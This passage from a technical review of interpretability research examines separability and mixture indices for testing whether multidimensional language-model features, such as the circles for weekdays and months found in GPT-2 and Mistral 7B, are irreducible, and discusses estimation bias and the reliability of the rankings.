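When the features are rare, the point cloud is nearly a cross, and the mixture condition is the relevant one. As the features become more common, more points lie off the axes and the dependence between the features weakens, until the pair satisfies the separability condition.

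These figures assume that the strengths vary. If each feature always had the value 1 when active, every point in the cloud would lie at (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would then reduce the mutual information to 0.05 bits, because one coordinate would be proportional to the sum of the two features, which is the same for 99.5 per cent of the points. The pair would count as nearly separable, but it would split into the sum and the difference of the features rather than the features themselves.

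Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition in which features need to be independent only "on their shared domain", meaning the inputs on which all of them are active. In the sparse pair, 100 inputs activate both features, and the strengths are independent on those inputs. The hypothesis therefore allows the pair to be two separate features, which agrees with the mixture condition.

### Why exact points are always mixtures

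Applied strictly, the mixture condition makes even the ring of weekdays reducible. Suppose a model represented each day by one exact point and all seven days were equally common. The line through Monday and Tuesday would then hold two sevenths of the probability, and the other five days would lie off it. A single point with positive probability is enough to make any two-dimensional feature a mixture, because every line through that point has positive probability too. For example, a model's map of cities would be a mixture if one text in ten mentioned London and London always had the same position on the map.

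We learn little about the week from these pieces. Any two days lie on a line, so there are 105 ways to divide the seven days into three pairs and a single day, and none is better than the others. Theis proved that the split into independent parts is essentially unique, but this example shows that a split into flat pieces need not be unique.

The strict verdict is partly defensible. If a model only ever used seven vectors to represent days, either seven one-dimensional features with suitable directions or one two-dimensional feature would reproduce them exactly. The one-dimensional description is worth taking seriously because months formed a circle in the toy network of Prieto and co-authors, where every feature had a single direction by construction.

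But the same argument applies to every feature a language model represents. A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length has only finitely many possible inputs, so every feature cloud is a finite set of points. Under the strict definition, any feature with at least two dimensions and two different values is therefore a mixture, and no multidimensional feature is irreducible.

If we instead treat the observed points as a sample from a smooth distribution, the strict condition never holds, because a smooth distribution in the plane gives every line a probability of zero. Adding even the slightest two-dimensional noise to the cross would stop it from being a mixture. The condition always holds for finitely many points, so the shape of the cloud makes no difference in either case.

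In real text, each weekday is a widely scattered set of points instead of a single point. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues measured a typical scatter within each day of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Much of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days alike, and removing these shifts reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. The days still formed clusters with some width, so the strict condition would give different answers depending on whether one treated the clusters as finite samples or as smooth distributions.

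*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) has a related requirement. It assumes that a model builds each activation from at most K features out of a large dictionary, and proves that no other dictionary of comparable efficiency can describe the activations exactly. The proof requires the features to be "K-rich", meaning that for any K features, no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces can contain all the combinations of values that occur when exactly those features are active. If K is at least 2, a finite set of combinations always fails, because each one lies on a line through the origin, which is a lower-dimensional subspace.

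If texts can be of any length, a feature can have infinitely many possible values, which can satisfy the requirement of Peng and colleagues. The mixture problem remains, however, because there are only countably many texts, and their probabilities cannot add up to 1 unless at least one is positive.

Engels and colleagues soften the mixture condition, as they do separability, because real data may not satisfy it precisely. Another reason to soften it is that any finite set of points satisfies the strict condition too easily. The ε-mixture index therefore replaces the line with a band of some width, so that points close to the line count, and measures how much of the cloud lies in the band, so that one common value does not determine the result.

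Measuring the share distinguishes cases that the strict condition treats alike. A one-hot code for seven equally common breeds occupies six dimensions, and a five-dimensional flat set through six of its corners contains six sevenths of the cloud. For seven equally common weekdays on a circle, no line contains more than two sevenths of the cloud.

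## Estimating the two indices from data

To apply the two conditions to recorded activations, Engels and colleagues replace each yes-or-no question with a number. For separability this is the index S(f) = min I(a; b), the smallest mutual information over all rotations and splits. For mixtures it is the ε-mixture index, the largest share of the cloud that fits in a thin band:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

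Here P is a probability, E is an average over the cloud, and the maximum is over all vectors v and numbers c. Since v·f is a weighted sum of the feature's coordinates, the points in a plane where v·f + c = 0 form a straight line. A point's distance from this line is proportional to |v·f + c|. The square root is the root mean square (rms) of |v·f + c|, which serves as the cloud's typical distance from the line. The band extends on each side of the line to a fraction ε of that distance. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in their examples.

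A low S suggests that a feature is separable, and a high M suggests that it is a mixture. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high S and a low M.

### Mutual information on a grid

For a two-dimensional cloud, Engels and colleagues estimate S as follows:

1. Subtract the mean, divide all coordinates by the rms length of the points, and multiply by √2. A round cloud then has a variance of 1 along each axis, and a ring has a radius of √2.
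2. Turn the cloud through each of 1,000 angles.
3. At each angle, clip the data to a 6-by-6 square centred on the origin, so that a few stray points do not stretch the grid.
4. Divide the square into 40 columns and 40 rows, and record the share of points p(a, b) in each cell.
5. Put these shares into the formula for mutual information, with the shares in each column and row as p(a) and p(b).

The smallest of the 1,000 results is the estimate of S. Each result is a plug-in estimate, meaning that it uses the observed shares in place of the true probabilities.

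A thousand angles are more than enough, because even over a full turn each step moves a point on the ring by only about a seventeenth of the width of a cell. A quarter turn would suffice, since turning the axes by 90 degrees only swaps the two coordinates and changes a sign. The main errors in S come from the grid and the number of points.

The values of S given earlier for idealised weekdays and months follow from

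I(a; b) = H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b)

where H is the entropy, which for n equally likely values is log₂ n bits. Take seven equally common points at equal steps around a circle. Together the two coordinates identify the point, so H(a, b) = log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. If one point lies on the first axis, the other six share their a-values in pairs. For those six, a leaves one bit undecided, so H(a) = 2.81 − 6/7 = 1.95 bits. The seven b-values are all different, which makes H(b) equal to H(a, b), and these two terms cancel. The result is S = 1.95 bits.

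Twelve points allow a better arrangement, because the axes can run midway between neighbouring points. Each coordinate then takes six values, each shared by two points, so its entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. The mutual information is 2.58 + 2.58 − 3.58 = 1.58 bits. If the axes run through points instead, each coordinate has an entropy of 2.75 bits and the mutual information rises to 1.92 bits.

### Searching for the best band

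Engels and colleagues find the maximum in M by gradient descent, which adjusts v and c in small steps that improve the result. The share of points in a band is unsuitable for this because it changes only when a point crosses the edge. Most very small movements of the band leave the share unchanged, so its gradient is zero and does not show how to adjust v and c.

They therefore give each point partial credit:

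σ( (ε − d) / T )

Here d is |v·f + c| divided by its rms value, T is the temperature, and σ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. At T = 1 the credit varies slowly, from 0.52 for a point on the line to 0.13 for a point two rms distances away. At T = 0.01 the band has nearly sharp edges, with a credit of 0.993 at d = 0.05 and 0.007 at d = 0.15.

The search takes 10,000 steps, each using all the points, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a temperature that falls linearly from 1 to 0. Engels and colleagues then use the sharp inequality to count the points in the final band. Processing each of their synthetic clouds took about a minute.

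Starting with a high temperature helps the search find the general region of a good band before it settles on details, but does not guarantee that it will find the best one. For seven exact points, each of the 21 lines through two of them is equally good. For a perfect ring, the gradient is zero by symmetry for any band through the centre, so a search that starts there stays there, even though the best band lies near the edge and holds almost five times as many points. Real data are never perfectly symmetrical, so a search is unlikely to stay exactly there, but it could still stop at another inferior band.

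The problem is avoidable in two dimensions because a band has only an angle and an offset. A computer can try 1,000 angles, sort the points along each direction and slide the band across them.

### Four synthetic clouds

Engels and colleagues tried both procedures on four artificial clouds, which we call A to D. The figures for mutual information come from the first version of their paper:

| Cloud | Share in best band | Smallest mutual information | Verdict in the captions |
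|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.96% | At least 0.5 bits | Likely a mixture, likely not separable |
| B | 17.84% | At least 0.5 bits | Unlikely to be a mixture, likely not separable |
| C | 7.94% | Below 0.5 bits | Unlikely to be a mixture, likely separable |
| D | 25.90% | Below 0.5 bits | Likely a mixture, likely separable |

Cloud A consists of two straight lines and a two-dimensional scatter, and the best band follows one of the lines. The share of 63.96 per cent comes from the later version of the paper; the first version gave 36.21 per cent. The first search may have found a poorer band, or the cloud itself may have changed.

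Only cloud B passes both tests. The panel label for cloud D is "irreducible", but according to the caption the feature is likely a mixture and likely separable, either of which would make it reducible. The label is presumably a mistake.

The captions imply a cut-off somewhere between 17.84 and 25.90 per cent for M and at 0.5 bits for S. Engels and colleagues do not derive either number. In the later version of the paper, they acknowledge that the degree of reducibility may be subjective.

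### What simple shapes score

The paper gives no scale for M, so we calculated M for some simple shapes. The calculations use the fact that if the projections v·f have standard deviation s and the line lies at a distance t from their mean, then the rms distance from the line is √(s² + t²). A band far from the middle of the cloud is therefore wider than one through the middle.

For a Gaussian cloud, the projection onto any direction is a bell curve. A band centred on the mean extends 0.1 standard deviations to either side and holds 7.97 per cent of the points. Moving the band t standard deviations from the mean makes it √(1 + t²) times as wide, but the density of points falls by a factor of exp(t²/2), which is larger for any nonzero t. The central band therefore holds the most points, and M is about 8 per cent, which is almost exactly cloud C's score.

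On a circle of radius 1, each coordinate has a variance of 1/2, so a band at a distance t from the centre has a half-width of

h = 0.1 √(1/2 + t²)

A band through the centre has h = 0.071. It crosses the circle twice and covers an arc of 8.1 degrees each time, or 4.5 per cent of the circle in total. A band near the edge covers much more of the circle, because the circle there runs almost parallel to it. Coverage is greatest when the outer side of the band just touches the circle, which means t + h = 1. Solving this gives t = 0.887 and h = 0.113, so the inner side lies at 0.773. The band then contains every point within arccos 0.773 = 39.4 degrees of the point of contact, which is an arc of 78.7 degrees, or 21.9 per cent of the circle.

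For seven exact points, M is the largest fraction that fits in one band. The middle one of three neighbours lies 0.377 radii from the line through the other two, but the band there is only 0.215 radii wide. No other three points fit in a narrower band, so a band holds at most two, and M = 2/7 = 28.6 per cent. With twelve points, three neighbours fit because they need a width of 0.134 radii and the band there is 0.234 radii wide. Four neighbours don't fit because they need 0.259 radii and the band there is 0.219 radii wide, so M = 3/12 = 25 per cent.

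The next table adds the cross from the discussion of mixtures, with half its points on each of two perpendicular lines, and shows how the scores depend on ε:

| Cloud | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.0% | 8.0% | 15.9% |
| Perfect circle | 15.6% | 21.9% | 30.4% |
| Twelve exact points on a circle | 16.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Seven exact points on a circle | 28.6% | 28.6% | 42.9% |
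| Cross | 51.0% | 52.0% | 54.1% |

The cross scores about the same at every ε, because half its points lie exactly on the centre line of the best band. The Gaussian cloud's scores are nearly proportional to ε, so they mostly reflect the width of the band. Comparing several values of ε would therefore help distinguish a real line from a cloud that happens to have many points in a band of a particular width.

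The table also shows that the labels in the captions are hard to apply to circles. At ε = 0.1, seven exact points, an idealised week, score higher than cloud D, which Engels and colleagues call a likely mixture. By that standard the week would also be a likely mixture, although it is the standard example of an irreducible feature. Twelve exact points score just below cloud D, and a perfect circle scores between the clouds given the two different labels. Scatter usually lowers the score by pushing points out of the band, so the clusters of days found in real models tend to score lower than the idealised week.

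A high M also does not always indicate a line. A circle curves only slightly near its edge, and the test cannot distinguish a shallow arc from a straight segment if both fit in the band. The effect is smaller in higher dimensions. Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere project uniformly onto any axis and give an M of 10.6 per cent, the same as an evenly filled square. A filled disc gives 7.9 per cent, about the same as a Gaussian cloud.

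### Stretching the cloud

Like the strict mixture condition, the mixture index does not change when one stretches or shears the cloud. Replacing f by Af, where A is an invertible matrix, turns v·f into v·Af, which is the projection of the original cloud onto another vector. The maximum already covers all vectors, so it stays the same, and one need not whiten the cloud before computing M.

The disadvantage of M is that it does not detect when a cloud is nearly flat. A Gaussian cloud a hundred times as long as it is wide is close to a line for most practical purposes, but it still scores 8 per cent because the band narrows with the cloud. If all the points lie exactly on a line, their rms distance from it is zero, so the strict inequality becomes 0 < 0 and excludes every point. Such clouds are separable, so S still identifies them as reducible, but a user who looks only at M would miss them.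 It makes sense to check the cloud's variance in each direction first.

### A ring on a finite grid

The two coordinates of a perfect ring share infinite mutual information, but any grid gives a finite estimate. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger explain in *Estimating Mutual Information* that a binned estimate approaches the true value as one adds points and then shrinks the bins, provided the distribution has a proper density. If it has no such density, as with a ring of zero thickness in the plane, the estimate depends on the bin size and can grow without limit.

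We calculated what a perfect ring would score with the normalisation and the 6-by-6 square of Engels and colleagues, assuming an unlimited number of points:

| Grid | S |
|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 1.3 bits |
| 40 × 40 | 2.5 bits |
| 80 × 80 | 3.0 bits |

Halving the cell width adds one bit to the ring's score on average. The steps in the table are uneven because the score also depends on where the edge of the ring falls within a cell. A ring's inseparability in bits is therefore meaningful only when the grid is also stated. A cut-off of 0.5 bits would still classify the ring correctly on all three grids, but it would be harder to defend for a cloud whose score is closer to the cut-off.

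A real ring has some thickness, which makes the true mutual information finite and usually lowers the estimate. For a related case in *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information*, Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues mixed two independent, uniformly distributed signals, added Gaussian noise, and plotted the estimated mutual information against the rotation angle. As the noise increased, the curve became flatter and its minimum moved away from the correct angle. Isotropic Gaussian noise is separable in every direction, so a lot of it can make any feature look separable. A low S for a noisy cluster may therefore reflect the noise more than the feature.

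### Too few points

Plug-in estimates of mutual information are too high in small samples. When a few points fall at random across many cells, some cells get more than their share and others get none, and the formula counts this unevenness as dependence. According to Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of points, and grows with the number of bins. It is also larger when the true information is low, because the points then spread over more cells. Averaging over repeated samples doesn't remove the error, since it goes in the same direction each time.

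The standard remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which adds

(K − 1) / (2N)

nats to an estimated entropy, where K is the number of occupied bins. The plug-in entropy is too low because of the curvature of the logarithm. As *minet*, a paper on software for inferring gene networks, explains, underestimating a probability causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same amount.

Mutual information combines three entropies, so we correct each of them. If the points occupy K₁ columns, K₂ rows and K₁₂ cells, the correction lowers the mutual information by

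(K₁₂ − K₁ − K₂ + 1) / (2N)

nats. Suppose a feature fills a square evenly, and the sides of the square are parallel to the axes. The true mutual information is zero. On the grid of Engels and colleagues, the square covers 24 columns, 24 rows and 576 cells. With 10,000 points nearly all of these cells are occupied, and the correction is 529/20,000 = 0.026 nats, or 0.04 bits. With fewer points, we calculated the following average results:

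| Points | Plug-in estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.7 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.44 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.04 bits | 0.00 bits |

With 1,000 points, the uncorrected estimate for a perfectly separable feature is just below the cut-off of 0.5 bits. With 200 points, it is well above the cut-off, and the correction is too small because most cells are empty and K counts only the occupied ones. Kraskov and colleagues also warn that the first correction term is often insufficient. Choosing the smallest of 1,000 noisy estimates lowers the result somewhat, but this effect is accidental and can't be relied on to cancel the bias.

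Another remedy is to shuffle the data and subtract the mutual information that remains. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a neuroscience paper, did this with 100 random orderings that broke the connection between stimuli and responses. For a feature cloud, shuffling would mean randomly re-pairing the a-values and b-values. On the filled square, this correction removes nearly all the error, even with 200 points, because the shuffled cloud has the same distribution as the original.

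According to the same paper, shuffling leads to a slight underestimate when the true information is high. For example, a ring occupies only 76 cells of the grid, but after shuffling its points can fall in 400, so the shuffled cloud has a much larger bias than the ring. With 1,000 points, we estimate that the subtraction removes about a quarter of a bit too much, which is tolerable for a feature that scores above 2 bits.

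Engels and colleagues use bins of equal width. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* recommends bins with equal numbers of points for roughly Gaussian data, because the outermost equal-width bins contain very few points, which worsens the small-sample problem. A coarser grid also reduces the bias, but it blurs fine structure.

The mixture index also has small-sample errors. In a sample of 100 points from a Gaussian cloud, a band chosen in advance holds about 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The search compares many bands and keeps the fullest, which usually holds noticeably more than 8. M is therefore too high in small samples if the search is thorough, and too low if it misses the best band.

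Two of these errors are the most worrying because they make a feature look more irreducible than it is. An uncorrected plug-in estimate makes S too high, and an incomplete search makes M too low. A careful user would rule out both before reporting an irreducible feature, for instance by running both procedures on artificial clouds of known type with the same number of points as the data.

### Estimating without bins

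Kraskov and colleagues proposed an estimator that uses distances between neighbouring points instead of a grid. For each point, one

- finds its k-th nearest neighbour, measuring the distance between two points by the larger of their differences in a and in b,
- counts the number nₐ of other points whose a-value is closer than that distance, whatever their b-value, and
- counts the number n_b in the same way for b.

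The estimate, in nats, is

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(nₐ + 1) + ψ(n_b + 1) ]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If a and b are independent, many points resemble the chosen one in a but not in b, so the counts are large and the estimate is low. If the points lie along a narrow curve, those with a similar a-value often have a similar b-value too. The counts are then small, and the estimate is high.

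This method adapts to the data because the distances are short where points are dense. Its main advantage for testing separability is that it is accurate when the true value is near zero. For every independent pair that Kraskov and colleagues tried, the estimate was zero within statistical errors of about 0.001 to 0.0001 nats, though they could not prove that this always holds. They recommend k between 2 and 4 for most purposes, but much larger values when testing for independence, because a larger k reduces random fluctuations in the estimate.

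Rings remain difficult even for this method. Kraskov and colleagues tested it on a ring-shaped cloud with an adjustable inner radius, and their results disagreed seriously with previously published values. They could not explain the disagreement, but noted that the earlier values seemed to approach zero as the hole closed. This cannot be right, because the coordinates of a round cloud without a hole are still dependent unless the cloud is Gaussian. The method also assumes that no two points have the same coordinates, so one has to break ties by adding a tiny amount of noise.

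Stögbauer and colleagues combined this estimator with a search over rotations, much as Engels and colleagues later did with their grid. They whiten the data and compute the mutual information at about 150 angles within a quarter turn. The estimates fluctuate from one angle to the next, so the lowest one may be low by chance. They therefore fit a smooth curve to the estimates, a sum of 3 to 15 waves, and choose the angle where the curve is lowest.

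They also record the average of the mutual information over all angles minus its minimum. This difference, which they call the variability, adds something that S alone leaves out:

| Cloud | Minimum | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| Filled square | Near zero | Large |
| Round Gaussian | Near zero | Near zero |
| Ring | High | Near zero |

The square and the Gaussian cloud are both separable, but only the square has a preferred pair of axes. Stögbauer and colleagues confirmed the other two rows in a test with seven signals, including a sine wave, a cosine wave of the same frequency and two Gaussian noises. The sine and cosine trace out a ring, so their true mutual information is infinite, but the estimate for the whole set of signals was 0.72 nats. The variability was near zero for both the sine-cosine pair and the Gaussian pair. Engels and colleagues already compute the mutual information at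 every angle, so they could report the variability without estimating anything new.

Even with a better estimator, someone must choose the value below which two components count as independent, and Stögbauer and colleagues also leave that choice to the user. One could base it on the shuffled data, by checking whether the estimate is larger than almost all of those from random pairings. With enough points, however, even a trivial dependence would pass this test. The test can show that a feature is not exactly separable, but how much dependence is enough to call it irreducible remains a matter of judgement.

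### More than two dimensions

Both indices apply to features of any dimension, but the grid quickly becomes impractical as the dimension increases. With 40 bins per axis, it has 1,600 cells in two dimensions, 64,000 in three and about 102 million in five. Almost all of them would be empty for any realistic number of points, and the bias would overwhelm the result. The number of angles also grows, and one has to try every way of dividing the coordinates into two groups.

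Part of the search can proceed one plane at a time, because any rotation is a sequence of rotations that each turn only two coordinates. Each such turn changes the total dependence among all the coordinates by exactly as much as it changes the mutual information between those two. Stögbauer and colleagues therefore minimize the mutual information of one pair at a time, going through the pairs repeatedly until the total stops falling. This procedure looks for single coordinates that depend on each other as little as possible, so one still has to sort them into groups and measure the dependence between the groups.

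Estimating mutual information between groups of many coordinates is a research field of its own. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) proposes a procedure for neural-network estimators. The procedure repeats the estimate on subsets of different sizes, checks whether it drifts with subset size, and extrapolates to remove the remaining bias. It also gives confidence intervals, which are rare in this field. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that most tests of such estimators use simple, low-dimensional distributions, so the estimators' accuracy on complex data is largely unknown. They built a broader set of tests that includes real images with a controlled amount of dependence.

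The mixture index takes less computation than the separability index in high dimensions, because a band between two parallel hyperplanes needs only one vector v and one offset c in any number of dimensions. Any lower-dimensional flat set fits inside such a band. But mixture scores are harder to compare across dimensions. In d dimensions, a hyperplane passes through any d points, so k equally common exact points always give M a value of at least d/k, as long as they do not all lie in one hyperplane. For example, twelve equally common months, each represented by an exact point, would score at least 33 per cent in four dimensions and 50 per cent in six.

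When Engels and colleagues search a language model for irreducible features, they avoid these difficulties by projecting each candidate cloud onto planes spanned by its principal components and testing the projections.

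## Weekdays, months and years in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidate clouds in language models. They grouped dictionary elements that pointed in similar directions, because a feature that fills a plane should produce several elements close to that plane. For each group, they ran the SAE over many activations, set every coefficient outside the group to zero and added up the remaining vectors. They dropped inputs that activated no element of the group. The resulting cloud should show one feature without the rest of the activation.

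On artificial data containing two circles in perpendicular planes, this procedure recovered both circles almost exactly, though Engels and colleagues had told the clustering algorithm to look for two groups. The right number of groups is unknown for a language model. For GPT-2, they set the number to 1,000 when clustering the roughly 25,000 elements of a published layer-7 SAE. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs with 65,536 elements each, too many for the same algorithm. They instead linked each element of the layer-8 SAE to its two nearest neighbours in direction, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group. This gave about 2,700 groups with between 2 and 1,000 elements. The weekday group appeared over a fairly wide range of similarity thresholds, but a very low threshold merged all the elements into one group and a very high one left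 each element in its own group.

### Circles found by eye

Engels and colleagues found the circles by looking at plots of about 500 GPT-2 groups and about 2,000 Mistral groups, although the pseudocode in the paper ends with an automatic test for irreducibility. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral they found circles for the days and months, but no other "obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features".

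These plots show what the SAE reconstructs, which may differ from what the model represents. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who study groups of SAE elements that are active together, consider it unclear whether such elements represent the weekday circle well. Engels and colleagues also projected Mistral's original layer-8 activations on questions about weekdays onto the plane they had found from the group of SAE elements. The days again formed a clear circle, so the circle is not just an artifact of the SAE.

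Mistral's circles also contain points for words other than days and months. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between December and January. This might suggest that Mistral uses the whole circle as a continuous scale. Gupta and colleagues found that the gaps between days were largely empty when Llama 3.1 8B processed natural text, but they examined only passages that ended in the name of a day, so their test excluded "weekend".

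A simpler explanation, however, is that "weekend" activates the SAE elements for both Saturday and Sunday. An SAE adds its elements with non-negative coefficients, so their sum has to point somewhere between the two days. The position of "weekend" therefore shows that the model relates it to both days, but not that positions between other days mean anything.

### The rankings

A cloud rebuilt from dozens of elements can have dozens of dimensions, far too many for the grid. Engels and colleagues therefore projected each GPT-2 cloud onto four planes, spanned by principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. They computed both indices in each plane, averaged the scores over the four planes, and ranked all 1,000 clusters by

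(1 − M) · S

Engels and colleagues call this product "just one of many possible ways" to combine the two scores, and they also obtained a second set of ranks. They plotted each circle in the plane that shows it best:

| Circle in GPT-2 | Components plotted | Rank by (1 − M) · S | Rank in the other ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 2 and 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Months | 2 and 3 | 28 | 105 |
| Years | 3 and 4 | 15 | 12 |

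If the ranking had nothing to do with circles, the chance that three given clusters would all rank in the top 28 would be about 1 in 50,000, and the chance that they would all rank in the top 105 would be about 1 in 900. The indices clearly depend on some property that these clusters have and most others lack.

But Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three clusters because they looked like circles, and wrote on a poster for the paper, "Our manually identified clusters score highly!" The ranking thus shows that the indices match human judgement about three striking shapes, but not that the indices alone are enough to discover features. Someone using only the ranking to find all three circles would have had to look through 25 other clusters and recognise the circles among them. That is still much less work than inspecting 500 plots, so the ranking could help researchers decide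 which clusters to look at first.

The product also ranks the clusters mostly by S, because 1 − M varies less. Among the idealised shapes we scored, 1 − M ranges only from 0.48 for the cross to 0.92 for the Gaussian cloud, while S ranges from zero to about 2.5 bits for a ring on the 40-by-40 grid. The fall of the months from 28th to 105th place shows how much a single rank can depend on the choice of formula.

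### A cone rather than a ring

The circles do not appear in the first two components because, according to Engels and colleagues, the first component represents the feature's intensity, so the whole object is closer to a cone than to a flat ring.

The way they formed the groups makes this shape likely. Elements with similar directions have a direction in common, which we can call m. If a token names a day at angle θ with intensity r, its point in the cloud is roughly

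r (h · m + cos θ · v + sin θ · w)

where v and w span the plane of the circle and h is a constant. A larger r moves the point further along m and also further from the cone's axis. If r were always the same, the points would form a ring. As r varies, they spread over the surface of a cone with its tip at the origin, or along seven straight lines from the tip if there are only seven exact angles.

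How strongly a text mentions a day (r) and which day it mentions (θ) seem to be separate pieces of information, and may even be statistically independent. Under the separability condition, a smooth cone still counts as one three-dimensional feature, because no rotation turns r and θ into separate coordinates.

The cone shape also lowers the score of the plane in which the circle appears. Viewed along the cone's axis, rings of many sizes overlap and partly fill the hole. We calculated the mutual information between the two coordinates for a continuous circle of angles with different ranges of intensity. It is about 0.64 bits if the intensity is spread evenly between half its maximum and its maximum, but only 0.17 bits if the range starts at zero, well below the cut-off of 0.5 bits. A perfectly circular feature could therefore look separable simply because its intensity varies a lot. Dividing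 each point by its intensity before computing S would avoid this, but would test the ring instead of the cone.

Gupta and colleagues found a related use of distance from the centre in Llama, where it reflected how strongly their prompts favoured one day. The prompts expressed different degrees of confidence in two possible days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." When the two days were equally likely, the activations lay 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when one day was certain, but they stayed about as close in angle to one of the days.

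The first component mostly followed clock time, not intensity, in the prompts where Gupta and colleagues combined 22 times with all seven days. Of the variation between hours, 99.8 per cent lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Since every time occurred with every day, time and day were independent by design, and the cloud must have been close to a cylinder, which is separable. Whether the three-dimensional object around the weekday circle is reducible can therefore depend on which texts one collects.

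### What averaging over planes can miss

Suppose that a perfect ring lies in components 2 and 3, and that the other components are independent of it and of each other. Only one of the four planes contains the whole ring. The other three pair independent components, so S is zero there. The ring scores 2.5 bits in its own plane, but the average over all four is about 0.6. A cluster that scored 0.7 bits in every plane would rank above it if their M scores were similar.

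The test also covers only four of the ten planes that pairs of the five components form. A slightly elongated ring could lie in components 2 and 4 if the variance of some unrelated property fell between the variances of the ring's two coordinates. None of the tested planes would then show the ring. Taking the highest S instead of the average would help only with a ring that lies in one of the tested planes.

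Some three-dimensional objects are irreducible even though no plane spanned by two principal components shows it. Suppose a solid box with three different side lengths is divided into eight smaller boxes by three cuts through the centre, and four of these, no two sharing a face, are evenly filled with points. The principal components run along the sides of the original box. From the front, the side or above, the cloud looks like an evenly filled rectangle, because exactly one filled box lies behind each quarter of the view. S is therefore zero in every tested plane. But the object is irreducible, because the upper half contains points only in two opposite quarters and the lower half only in the other two, so a point's height depends on its horizontal position.

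The opposite mistake, classing a mixture as irreducible, is probably more common in practice. The one-hot code for seven breeds of dog is an obvious mixture in its full six dimensions, where M is 86 per cent, but its seven points can form a regular heptagon when projected onto a plane. In that plane the breeds would score exactly the same as seven idealised weekdays on both indices. The code has the same variance in all six directions, so small correlations between breeds would decide which plane has the most variance.

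Projection can pull apart points that share a line, or hide a flat piece by flattening everything else onto it, so a low M in a plane doesn't rule out a mixture in the full space. One could check this for the weekdays by computing M on the first six components together. M should rise sharply if the weekdays have separate directions that only form a circle in projection, like the months in the toy network of Prieto and co-authors.

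### High scorers that nobody could interpret

Eight clusters ranked above the weekdays. Engels and colleagues plotted the highest-scoring clusters twice, colouring the points first by current token and then by next token. Colouring by current token showed clear patterns in all of them. In their discussion, they single out only two clusters besides the weekdays, one for the word "such" and one for "B". In both, points with the same next token tended to lie together, which the current token did not seem to explain.

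Engels and colleagues suggest that this might support the idea of belief states. Other researchers had found that activations in small transformers trained on artificial sequences form geometric patterns that represent probabilities for the hidden state of the process generating the sequence. A language model might similarly use the "such" cluster to represent several possible continuations, though two plots with some visible grouping are weak evidence for this.

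They also say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable multidimensional features. Such features may be rare, or the clustering may fail to find them. Some high-scoring clusters may be real features whose meaning nobody has recognised. An irreducible feature need not correspond to a familiar human concept, so a lack of interpretation doesn't prove that a high score is wrong.

The clear patterns by current token could also come from a mixture in which each element of a group responds to a different token. Such a cloud is close to a one-hot code, and its projections can still score well. Leaving out the inputs on which the whole group is inactive strengthens this effect through Berkson's paradox. Scores could also be high because S is biased upward in small samples, and a rarely active group produces few points. One could distinguish these explanations by reporting the number of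 points in each cluster, shuffling the coordinates and computing M in more dimensions.

Engels and colleagues do not report comparing their ranking with one for random groups of elements, which would be a further control. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used random groups as a control when searching Google's Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Levinson grouped SAE elements by direction and selected 13 groups with a suitable shape. Among random groups with the same distribution of sizes, three passed the same geometric screening. Levinson then tested whether a point's position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single element of the group. Five of the 13 real groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three random groups did.

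Levinson's shapes and criteria differ from those of Engels and colleagues, so these numbers don't apply directly to the GPT-2 ranking. But they show that a group of unrelated elements can pass a geometric test, and that a prediction test can help exclude such groups. Without a similar comparison for GPT-2, we cannot tell how many random groupings of its elements would score as high as the weekdays.

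### Later work on newer models

We found no later study that reports the separability index or the mixture index for a newer model, but researchers have reproduced the weekday circle several times. Gupta and colleagues studied it in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) reproduces it in Gemma-2-2b and finds a cleaner version in the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. These results make it very unlikely that the circle is specific to one model, but the studies do not test whether it is irreducible.

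Studies that do assign scores measure other properties. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) compares how well circles, lines and other shapes fit the representations of dates and times in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. It also uses the letter S, but for the quality of the fit. A circle can fit well even if its points would fail the mixture test. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) repeats the cosine similarity grouping and principal component analysis on GPT-2, but evaluates the results with its own metrics. It ignores groups of three or fewer elements because the information it looks for probably needs more than three dimensions.

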